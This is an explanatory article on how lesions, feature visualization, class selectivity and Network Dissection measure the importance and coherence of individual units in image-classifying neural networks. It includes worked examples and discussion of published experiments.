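# How lesions, feature visualization, selectivity and Network Dissection measure the importance and coherence of neurons

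## Importance, coherence and the four tools

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through many small components called neurons. To learn how a trained network works, researchers often start with one neuron and ask whether the network's performance depends on it (importance) and whether it responds to one recognizable thing, such as fur or snow (coherence). They have four common tools for this. They can delete the neuron and measure the damage (a lesion), synthesize an input that excites it (feature visualization), measure how unevenly it responds to different categories of input (selectivity), or compare its activity with labeled image regions (Network Dissection). The tools often give conflicting results for the same neuron, largely because they measure different things.

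### Units, activations and accuracy

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of its inputs followed by an activation function that transforms the sum. One common activation function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation, which changes from input to input. The weights change only during training, when an algorithm gradually adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on example images. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its input. The training labels determine what the last layer should output, but nobody specifies what the layers in between, called hidden layers, should respond to, so researchers need tools to find out.

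Most networks in this literature classify images, and most of those are convolutional, meaning that they apply each detector at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) compares the activations of a convolutional layer to a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the detector, or channel. Each channel therefore produces a grid of activations, called a feature map. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses "unit" for either a single neuron in an ordinary layer or an entire feature map in a convolutional one. Terminology varies, and *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, also uses "neuron" for a single element of a feature map.

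A classifier chooses among categories called classes. Its output layer gives each class a score, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images that the researchers held back from training. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It has 13 convolutional layers, the last of which has 512 units. The network answers correctly 53.3% of the time, while random guessing would be correct 0.27% of the time.

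### Two properties that can come apart

A unit's importance is how much the network's performance depends on it, and its coherence is how consistently it responds to one recognizable feature of the input. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) proposed both terms for groups of units, but they also apply to single units.

Freiesleben makes almost the same distinction in other terms. For him, part of a network represents a concept only if it meets two conditions. The part must activate when the concept is present ("coactivation"), and removing or manipulating the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the network's predictions ("functional role"). For example, part of a network represents addition if it activates each time the network adds, and if the network without it fails at sums that it could do before.

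Neither property guarantees the other, because coherence depends on what activates the unit, while importance depends on how the rest of the network uses that activation. For example, a unit could respond only to fur while later layers give it almost no weight.

A unit might also be redundant, meaning that other units carry the same information and deleting the unit changes little. Morcos and colleagues suggest that dropout, a common training technique, could cause redundancy. Dropout switches off random units during training, and a network with enough capacity could become robust to this by copying the information in one unit into several others. Redundancy is hard to spot from labels, because units with the same label may not be copies. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, has multiple detectors for floppy ears, which appear to differ in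 the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them.

A unit can also matter without being coherent. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. The standard example, from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is a unit in InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* argues that no subtle common property explains this, because images synthesized to excite the unit show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Later layers could still combine such a unit with others to tell the classes apart. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports something similar in brains, where neurons with no clear preference often carry a good deal of information about the task, especially in combination.

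The evidence on whether important units also tend to be coherent is mixed. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's preference for one class was a poor predictor of its importance. In the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied, units that were important to many classes matched labelled concepts better than the other units did. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because the two teams measured importance and coherence in different ways.

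### The tools

To lesion or ablate a unit, researchers fix its activation at a constant, usually zero, and measure how the network's performance changes. Räuker and colleagues point out that if a unit robustly and uniquely detects dogs, the network should get worse at classifying dogs without it. The size of the drop in performance measures the unit's importance, but it can vary with which other units the researchers have also disturbed. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, note that the network was trained with the unit present, so a lesion cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a unit in the first place.

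Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to increase a unit's activation. A person has to interpret the resulting image, and a single image can mislead. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a unit whose first synthesized image suggested the tops of dog heads, including the eyes. A more varied set of synthesized images, some without eyes, suggested that the unit responded to fur texture. Real images from a dataset that strongly activated the unit broadly supported that reading, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

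Selectivity reduces a unit's behaviour to one number. Morcos and colleagues average the unit's activation over the test images of each class (for a feature map, they first average over all positions). They then compute the class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation across all the other classes. Because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, the index runs from 0, when the unit has the same average activation for every class, to 1, when it is active for only one class. A unit twice as active for its top class as for the others scores 1/3. Morcos and colleagues note that the index is an imperfect measure of information, because a unit with a little information about every class would score low. The index can also understate coherence, because a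 unit that reliably detects fur responds to dozens of animal classes and may therefore have only a modest score.

Network Dissection matches units directly and automatically to labelled concepts, because visualizations reduce a network to images "which themselves must be interpreted", as *Network Dissection* (2017) puts it. Researchers compare the image regions where a unit is most active with regions labelled "tree", "wheel" and so on. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, and a unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept passes a chosen threshold. The results depend on the list of concepts and, as Räuker and colleagues add, on the variety of the images and the quality of the labels. Some visual patterns have no convenient name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling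 water, an example from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

Of the four tools, only lesioning intervenes on the network itself and measures the effect on its output. Selectivity and Network Dissection are observational. Researchers run images through an unaltered network and record how the neuron responds. Feature visualization also involves an intervention, but on the input. Olah and colleagues say that it establishes a causal link, since everything in the synthesized image is there because it made the neuron fire more. That seems right about the link from the image to the neuron, but a synthesized image is no evidence about the link from the neuron to the network's output.

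Freiesleben raises this objection against both feature visualization and Network Dissection. He asks whether a classifier gets worse at recognizing cats when it loses a unit that seems to respond to cat heads. Leavitt and Morcos think that an evocative picture or a neat verbal description makes it tempting to skip this question and assume that the unit handles a clearly bounded part of the task. Bau and colleagues combined dissection with the removal of units to find out whether a unit that activates on trees plays a causal role or reflects a spurious correlation.

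Much of this toolkit came from neuroscience. Physiologists have long characterized neurons by their preferred stimuli. Most famously, Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. The selectivity index is modelled on indices used in neuroscience. Neuroscientists have used lesions too, but silencing one neuron at a time is easy in an artificial network and, as Barrett and colleagues note, technically difficult in a living brain.

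### A worked example

A toy network small enough to check by hand shows how far the tools can diverge. It has three classes (cat, dog and car), a test set with one image of each, and three units with these activations:

| Unit | Cat image | Dog image | Car image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The score for cat is A + B, the score for dog is C, and the score for car is always 1, so the network answers "car" whenever both other scores are below 1. The next table shows the network's answer to each image, with the scores for cat, dog and car in brackets, before and after several lesions that set activations to zero.

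| Lesion | Cat image | Dog image | Car image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | cat (16, 4, 1) | dog (0, 4, 1) | car (0, 0, 1) | 3/3 |
| A | cat (8, 4, 1) | dog (0, 4, 1) | car (0, 0, 1) | 3/3 |
| C | cat (16, 0, 1) | car (0, 0, 1) | car (0, 0, 1) | 2/3 |
| A and B | dog (0, 4, 1) | dog (0, 4, 1) | car (0, 0, 1) | 2/3 |

Deleting either A or B alone doesn't change the accuracy, because the other still raises the cat score to 8. A researcher who deleted only one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, but deleting both lowers the accuracy by a third, because the network then mistakes the cat for a dog. C has no such backup, so deleting it alone lowers the accuracy by a third.

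Selectivity ranks the units in the opposite order. For A, μ_max is 8 and μ_rest is 0, so the index is 8/8 = 1, the highest possible value. For C, μ_max is 4 and the other two classes average (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so the index is (4 − 2)/(4 + 2) = 1/3. The most selective units are the ones that can be removed individually without hurting the network's performance.

For Network Dissection, suppose that each image counts as one region and that a unit is "on" wherever its activation is above zero. C is on for the cat and the dog. If the list of concepts includes "animal", the overlap is perfect and C has an IoU of 1. If the list contains only "cat", "dog" and "car", C's highest IoU is 1/2, because it shares one image out of two with either "cat" or "dog". C responds to the same images in both cases, but with the shorter list it might even be mistaken for a polysemantic unit, one that mixes cats with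 dogs, because that list has no single word for what it responds to.

The table of activations does not determine what a feature visualization of C would look like, since that depends on the layers below. The visualization might well show fur, which would be a reasonable clue to why C responds to cats and dogs but not to cars. But a reader could not tell from it that deleting C makes the network classify the dog as a car.

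Of the four tools, only the lesion can detect how the rest of the network uses a neuron. If only the cat score changed, from A + B to A alone, every activation in the first table would stay the same. A would still have a selectivity of 1, match "cat" perfectly, and yield the same synthesized image. But deleting A, which did not reduce accuracy in the original network, would now reduce it by a third, because the cat score would drop to 0 and the network would misclassify the cat image as "dog".

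## Matching units to labelled concepts with Network Dissection

The toy network treated each image as one region, but a unit in a real convolutional layer has a grid of activations and may respond to only one part of an image. Network Dissection therefore compares each unit's activations with labelled pixels. It scores how well the activations mark where a concept appears, for every concept on a long list.

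### From activations to a score

The list comes from Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which David Bau, Bolei Zhou and their colleagues at MIT compiled from five existing collections of labelled images. Its 1,197 concepts include scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". *Network Dissection* reports an average of 59,250 sample images per colour but only 38 per scene.

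Researchers run all of Broden through the network and record each unit's activation at every location in every image. They then set a separate threshold for each unit, which its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of those locations. This keeps units with generally large activations from getting larger regions than the others.

Feature maps are much coarser than photographs. In the last convolutional layer of the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues studied, each map is a 14 × 14 grid, while the input image has 224 × 224 pixels. Researchers therefore enlarge the map to the size of the labelled image, interpolating the values between grid points. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the unit's mask.

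The score for unit k and concept c is then

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the unit's mask on image x, L_c(x) is the region of that image with the label c, the bars denote the number of pixels, and the sums are over images. If the mask has 100 pixels, the labelled region has 500, and they share 60, then the union has 100 + 500 − 60 = 540 pixels and the IoU is 60/540 = 0.11. Most of the mask lies in the labelled region, but the score is low because the mask misses 88% of that region.

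Network Dissection sums the intersections and unions across images before dividing. If the unit also marks 100 pixels in a second image that does not contain the concept, the union grows to 640 pixels and the IoU falls to 60/640 = 0.09. The sums for each concept include only images with at least one label from the concept's category, because the original collections have different kinds of labels and some images have no material labels, for example. Firing on an image without material labels therefore doesn't lower a unit's score for "wood".

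A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. If it exceeds this threshold for several concepts, it gets only the label with the highest IoU. Researchers summarize a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, so ten units that all detect dogs add one to the total.

### How high the score can go

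The fixed size of the mask puts a ceiling on the score. Suppose that a concept covers 5% of all the pixels in Broden. A unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of them, so even if all of it lies on the concept, the IoU is 0.5/5 = 0.1. In general, if a concept covers a share F of the dataset's pixels, and F is above 0.005, the highest possible IoU is about 0.005/F. (The figure is approximate because enlarging the maps can change the size of the mask a little.)

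The rule about which images count does not raise this ceiling, because in the best case the whole mask already lies on the concept, and every pixel of the concept is in an image that counts. The rule can raise the scores of units that detect small concepts by removing some of their activations outside the concept from the union.

A concept that covers more than 12.5% of Broden can therefore hardly have a detector, since a unit's IoU with it could be at most about 0.005/0.125 = 0.04. Colours come close to this limit. Every pixel has one of 11 colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the dataset, and a unit that fired only on that colour could score at most about 0.055. The same score would be poor for a small object. Comparing detectors for different concepts by IoU is therefore risky, although IoU works better for comparing two units on the same concept. In their 2020 paper,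 Bau and colleagues let the mask cover 1% of locations, which doubles the maximum score.

### Detectors by layer, architecture and training

Detectors for colours and textures dominate the early layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, while detectors for objects and parts are more common in the last. Bau and colleagues found a similar progression in their scene classifier, a VGG-16 network. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25). The training labels named only scenes, such as "runway" or "hangar", so the network learned to detect airplanes and other objects without any labels for them.

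To compare architectures, *Network Dissection* counted unique detectors in the last convolutional layer of each network. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the paper, added DenseNet, which ranked just behind ResNet. Both papers suggest that deeper networks are more interpretable, but the layers also differ in width, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG had the highest ratio.

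An experiment on AlexNet suggests that widening a layer increases the number of unique detectors, up to a point. The researchers removed the fully connected layers at the end of the network and tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original, but many more unique detectors appeared. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not add significantly more. The researchers suggest that either AlexNet cannot separate more concepts or more concepts would not help it classify scenes.

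The number of unique detectors also depends on the training task. Networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, had more of them than networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show a single object. The team's explanation is that a scene contains many objects, so detecting them is useful. That is plausible, but part of the difference could come from the list of concepts, since Broden draws heavily on a collection of labelled scenes. If a network had separate units for a dozen breeds of dog and the list contained only "dog", all twelve would count as one unique detector.

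Zhou and colleagues also applied Network Dissection to networks trained without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

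A unit's label can change during training. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, two units detected roads before one became a car detector and the other an airplane detector. Zhou and colleagues also took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Places. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept, while one that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. Of the 117 units that changed, 47 switched to a concept with a similar shape and 31 to one with a similar texture. A label therefore describes a unit at one point in training, and it may be incomplete. The unit that switched from white dogs to waterfalls, for example, may have preferred white, ragged shapes throughout.

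### What a low score means

Freiesleben finds the method's story impressive but its quantitative results weak. The best match he found among the published examples had an IoU of about 0.3, and the papers set the threshold for a detector at 0.04 without explaining why. Even in ResNet, only a small fraction of units exceed that threshold, and only about a quarter of the concepts have a detector, while up to 37 units share the label "airplane".

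The *Network Dissection* project page gives the scores of the best units for five concepts in three networks trained on Places:

| Network | House | Dog | Train | Plant | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.293 | 0.126 | 0.172 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.137 | 0.203 | 0.145 | 0.139 | 0.164 |
| VGG-16 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.150 |

IoU is a strict measure, so these numbers look worse than they are. If a mask and a labelled region are the same size, an IoU of 0.293 means that they share about 45% of their pixels. But an IoU of 0.04 means that they share less than 8%, which is weak evidence for calling a unit a detector.

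The cut-off is at least well above chance. A mask that covered a random 0.5% of pixels would have an expected IoU of no more than about 0.005 with any concept, an eighth of the cut-off. Choosing the best of 1,197 concepts makes lucky matches more likely, so this comparison somewhat overstates the margin above chance. *Network Dissection* also reports that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The objection that the cut-off is arbitrary therefore still applies to claims about a particular unit, but not to comparisons between networks.

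A better reply to Freiesleben is that a unit can be useful for recognizing a concept without tracing its outline. In the scene classifier, unit 150 had an IoU of only 0.09 with "airplane". Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, which the network was not trained on, by counting an image as an airplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded a fixed value. This rule separated airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the segmentation network that supplied the 2020 paper's reference labels, which is designed to outline things, has a mean IoU of only 0.234 on objects.

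Still, a balanced accuracy of 85.6% makes the unit that researchers call an airplane detector sound more reliable than it is. Balanced accuracy gives airplanes and non-airplanes equal weight, but only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the rule is right 85.6% of the time for both groups and all classes are equally common, only about one in 85 of the images it flags shows an airplane. The unit carries a good deal of information about airplanes, but the network would need other units to identify them reliably.

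Human raters accepted labels from Network Dissection less often than descriptions written by people. For AlexNet trained on scenes, Zhou and colleagues first collected the written descriptions and kept the units whose descriptions other raters considered valid. Raters then saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a given phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer, where 194 of the 256 units had a valid description, raters accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of those written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The gap was widest for texture units in the last layer, at 39% against 96%, although there were only 23 of them.

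These raters saw only the regions that activated each unit most. The IoU has a milder form of this limitation because it counts only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, which on a 14 × 14 grid is about one grid point per image on average. It treats weaker activations as zero, but the next layer still receives them and may use them. If a unit fired strongly for lamps and moderately for a dozen other things, Network Dissection would label it a lamp detector.

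The IoU reveals some errors that the top images don't. Zhou and colleagues describe a weighted mixture of units that would look like a good head detector from its top image patches alone, because they consistently showed heads. Over the whole dataset, however, its IoU with "head" was lower than that of the best single unit.

### Concepts missing from the list

Network Dissection cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled. If a unit responds to such a concept, it gets either no label or the closest available one. In AlexNet, for example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". The human description may well be closer to what the unit responds to, since crosswalks are full of such lines.

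The simplest remedy is a longer list of concepts. In 2020, Bau and colleagues scored each unit against 1,825 concepts. They used a segmentation network to mark the concepts in images, so they could label any set of images without human help. However, the segmentation network makes mistakes, which affect the scores.

In another approach, compositional explanations, Mu and Andreas allowed labels that join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) describes the search, which starts with the single concepts that have the highest IoU for the unit. It then combines each of them with every other concept on the list, keeps the best combinations, and repeats this until the label reaches a maximum length. One unit's label began with "bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court" and grew to include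 baseball fields, tennis courts and more, which raised its IoU from 0.049 to 0.169.

This label suggests that the unit responds mainly to a single concept, something like a marked-out sports ground, that the list had no word for. But a polysemantic unit would also get a long label joined by ORs. To tell the two cases apart, a person has to look at the concepts and decide whether they have something in common.

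A higher IoU is also weak evidence that the longer label is better, because the search maximizes IoU and can always keep a single-concept label. Part of the gain can come from size alone. A concept that covers 0.1% of the pixels can overlap with at most a fifth of a mask that covers 0.5%, so adding small concepts can bring the label's area closer to the mask's.

Makinwa and colleagues therefore proposed a different measure, detection accuracy, which is the share of images containing the concept in which the unit's mask overlaps it at all. If a unit's mask overlaps a bus in 60 of 100 images with buses, its detection accuracy for "bus" is 0.6, no matter how much of each bus it covers. They compared single-concept labels with labels of up to three concepts in four scene classifiers. IoU was higher with the longer label for nearly every unit. Detection accuracy was higher with the single concept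 for 54% to 56% of units in three of the networks, but for only 38% in AlexNet.

They then asked which measure was more closely related to the network's behaviour. For each unit in the last layer of ResNet-18, they took the images in which the unit fired and its labelled concept was present, and measured how often the network classified those images correctly. Across units, this classification accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with the detection accuracy of single-concept labels and 0.04 with their IoU. Detection accuracy seems to capture something that IoU misses, but this evidence is only correlational, since they didn't remove any units to test whether the network relied on them.

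Detection accuracy ignores false alarms. The unit in the bus example would still score 0.6 if it also fired on 500 images of waterfalls. Its IoU would fall, however, and a compositional label could describe it as "bus OR waterfall". Neither measure is enough by itself, as Makinwa and colleagues found when they used detection accuracy to choose among the labels with the highest IoU. This selected single-concept labels for 438 of the 512 units, and both measures then correlated less well with the network's accuracy than they had for ordinary three-concept labels.

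### Units and other directions

Matching units to concepts assumes that single units are the right things to label. At each location, a layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers, which define a point in a 256-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of that space, but many other sets of perpendicular axes would describe the same point equally well. A new axis is a weighted mixture of the units. Earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues had found random mixtures of this kind no less interpretable than the units themselves. If that is right, there is no special reason to label individual units.

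*Network Dissection* tested this on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The team rotated the axes at random, making each new "unit" a mixture of all 256 old ones, and then scored the new units in the usual way. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, though it should have stayed about the same if concepts were equally easy to find in every direction. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number also dropped.

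The rotation loses no information. If f(x) is the layer's output, g is the rest of the network and Q is the rotation matrix, the rotated output is Qf(x). A network that undoes the rotation before applying g gives exactly the same answers as the original. To check that a network could also learn to use the rotated activations, Zhou and colleagues retrained the top layers of AlexNet from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate while one has far more units that match concepts.

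The experiment also serves as a random control for the 0.04 cut-off. Random mixtures produced about a fifth as many unique detectors as the real units did, so passing the cut-off does not by itself show that training has devoted a unit to a concept. But chance cannot account for most of the real units' detectors.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains why the units' own axes are special. The ReLU acts on each unit separately, so a rotation before it generally has a different effect from any rotation after it. The paper shows that the only invertible linear changes before a ReLU that can be matched by a linear change after it are reordering the units and multiplying them by positive numbers, both of which leave the set of axes in place.

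If that is the reason, removing the ReLU should reduce the units' advantage over other directions, and Godfrey and colleagues found that it did. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in a standard ResNet-50, but made no difference in a version without the ReLU at the output of its blocks. In ConvNeXt, a newer architecture that also has no activation function at that point, rotation increased the number. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units even before rotation, so the result doesn't show that all their directions were easy to interpret. The 2017 finding therefore holds only for some layers, and researchers should repeat the rotation before they assume that a new architecture's units are worth labelling.

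Some other directions might match concepts better than the units do, even where the units do better than random directions. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, used standard statistical methods to look for directions that account for much of the variation in a layer's activations. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, one of these methods, independent component analysis, found all seven properties they were looking for, such as the angle of an edge or the contrast between green and purple. However, they had based the list on an earlier study of individual neurons in the same layers, and they judged the matches by eye.

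Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, also study directions instead of single units, but they still use Network Dissection to name the directions they find. Their method learns two directions for each concept. The decoding direction indicates where in an image the concept is present. Researchers push the activations along the encoding direction to see how the network's prediction changes. This is close to the distinction between coherence and importance, because how well a direction detects a concept may not show whether the network uses it. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that their directions often score substantially better on measures of interpretability than those from principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorization, two older methods.

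### Removing the matched units

None of these matches answers Freiesleben's question about function. He expects that removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would do little harm to its ability to detect airplanes. Bau and colleagues did not run that test in their 2020 paper, but they combined dissection with lesions in two other networks.

In the scene classifier, they set each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero in turn and measured how well the network could still tell a given kind of scene from all the others. This is a two-way test in which guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the four units whose removal did the most damage had the labels "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". The team ranked the units on training images and then removed them in groups, without retraining, and measured the effect on separate images:

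| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other scenes followed the same pattern. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced the accuracy for that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The network seems to rely on a small group of units for each kind of scene, but the groups probably overlap. Ski resorts are one of 365 classes, so failing on all of them would lower the overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. The actual drop was 0.7 points, so some other scenes must have lost accuracy too.

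Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detectors are not spurious. The lesions show that these units matter, but the team chose the units by how much damage their removal caused and only then looked at their labels. Snow and mountains plausibly matter for recognizing a ski resort, but almost any outdoor label would have seemed reasonable. A stricter test would choose units by their labels and then predict what removing them should change.

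The team did this with an image generator, a network that turns random numbers into a picture. In a generator trained on photographs of churches, they picked the 20 units in one layer with the highest IoU for "tree" and set them to zero. This reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 generated images. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. In the opposite intervention, forcing 20 "door" units to high activations added doors, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree.

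This is much better evidence that the labels describe what the units do, because the labels determined which units to change and the predicted objects appeared or disappeared. The result does not automatically apply to classifiers. A generator produces the picture from its units' activations, so a "tree" unit helps to draw trees, while in a classifier the same label means only that the unit responds to trees.

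Even in generators, a group of 20 units rarely accounts for everything the network draws of a concept. Almost half of the tree pixels remained after the units were removed. In a generator of kitchens, one unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the network also drew large windows without activating it. *GAN Dissection* (2018) reports that, in a generator of conference rooms, removing 20 of 512 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on the units chosen, but only made tables and chairs smaller. The paper suggests that the network has not learned to leave chairs out because they are part of what defines a conference room. Another possible explanation is that units outside the chosen 20 also help to draw chairs.

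## Deleting units one at a time and comparing the damage with selectivity

Bau and colleagues identified the units whose removal most harmed a scene classifier and then looked at their labels. Two years earlier, Morcos and colleagues had compared damage with selectivity more broadly. They deleted units one at a time and found that deleting the most selective units usually did not cause the most damage. Other researchers have since disputed what this means, partly because deleting one unit at a time can miss units that matter.

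### How the lesions worked

The team tested three image classifiers. The smallest had two hidden layers and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, which contains small colour images in ten classes, and the third was a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet.

The researchers lesioned units by setting their activations to zero, without changing any weights. They deleted units one at a time, and also removed more and more of them in random order (a cumulative lesion) and plotted accuracy against the share of units removed. They averaged the curves over ten random orders, since any one order could happen to remove the important units first. On MNIST they removed units from all hidden layers, but in the two larger networks they removed them only from the last three.

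Deleting units tests only the directions that line up with individual units, but a network might rely on mixtures of units instead. The team therefore also added random noise to all units at once, which pushes the activations in a random direction. They scaled the noise to each unit's normal variation and gradually increased it.

### Memorization and the lesion curve

The first experiments compared whole networks. The team gave some of the training images random labels. These labels follow no pattern, so a network can only memorize them. The team expected memorization to use more of the network's capacity, which would make a random lesion more likely to remove units the network was using. Since a network cannot predict random labels for new images, they measured accuracy on the training images, where every network scored close to 100% before any lesions.

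Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster on all three datasets as units were removed, although more shuffling did not always mean a faster decline. They were also more sensitive to noise on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the difference was not limited to changes along individual units' axes.

The same pattern appeared without shuffled labels. The team trained 200 networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the initial weights, the order of the images and the learning rate (the size of the steps in training). The five networks that generalized best to new images withstood lesions better than the five that generalized worst.

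To compare many networks, the team reduced each lesion curve to the area under it, which is large if accuracy stays high until most units are gone. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings. The area had a Spearman correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy, on a scale from −1 (the two rankings are in opposite orders) to 1 (they are in the same order). Networks that withstood lesions better therefore generally had higher test accuracy.

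This could help researchers choose training settings without a separate set of test images. The team repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area. That setting was among the five best 83% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random pick. It was the best only 13% of the time, but its test accuracy was on average one percentage point below that of the best setting. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) later tested a related measure, how sensitive a network's training loss is to removing weights.

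Robustness to lesions also depends on the training method. Networks trained with dropout withstood the loss of about as many units as dropout had switched off during training. Beyond that point, performance again fell much faster in networks trained on shuffled labels than in those trained on true labels. Dropout protected the networks against a limited amount of damage without making them rely less on particular units.

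### Selectivity as a predictor of damage

Batch normalization keeps each unit's activations in a steady range during training. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with it were much more robust to cumulative lesions. Their units were less selective but had more mutual information with the class, meaning that a unit's activation gave more information about the class on average. This raised the possibility that highly selective units are not especially useful.

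Morcos and colleagues deleted units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting increase in the network's loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) on test images. On MNIST, the Spearman correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted the damage. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, too, deleting selective units did no more damage than deleting unselective ones.

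Depth alone could produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage, because units in later layers are more selective and deleting them does less damage. The team therefore calculated the correlation separately for each layer. Most of the negative relationship on CIFAR-10 came from the early layers, while in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated.

The choice of index did not seem to explain the result either. Mutual information, which also counts information about many classes, predicted damage poorly. Only the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network showed hints of a relationship.

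The team also compared selectivity with the summed size of a unit's weights, which earlier work on shrinking networks had found to predict importance. The two were unrelated on ImageNet and negatively correlated on CIFAR-10. This is weaker evidence, because two measures can each correlate moderately with damage without correlating with each other. But it shows that importance can be partly predictable even if selectivity is the wrong predictor. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) proposes another predictor, based on small networks. Deleting the units whose incoming weights had changed most from their random starting distribution tended to do the most damage in those networks.

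An independent study, *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), also found negative correlations between selectivity and damage in late layers (−0.32 and −0.10 in two fully connected layers of VGG-19). Deleting some units even improved performance.

These correlations show that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to how much the overall loss will rise when researchers delete that unit alone from one of these trained networks. High selectivity is therefore not good evidence of importance. The correlations do not show that selective units do nothing, because most units of any kind had little effect when deleted alone, as Barrett and colleagues point out. Selective units could also still have large effects on single classes, which an overall loss can hide.

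Morcos and colleagues also suggest that highly selective units may harm performance. A negative correlation between selectivity and importance is weak support for this, because the network may still perform better with selective units than without them, even if they matter less than other units. The comparison with batch normalization is inconclusive too, since that technique changes much more than selectivity.

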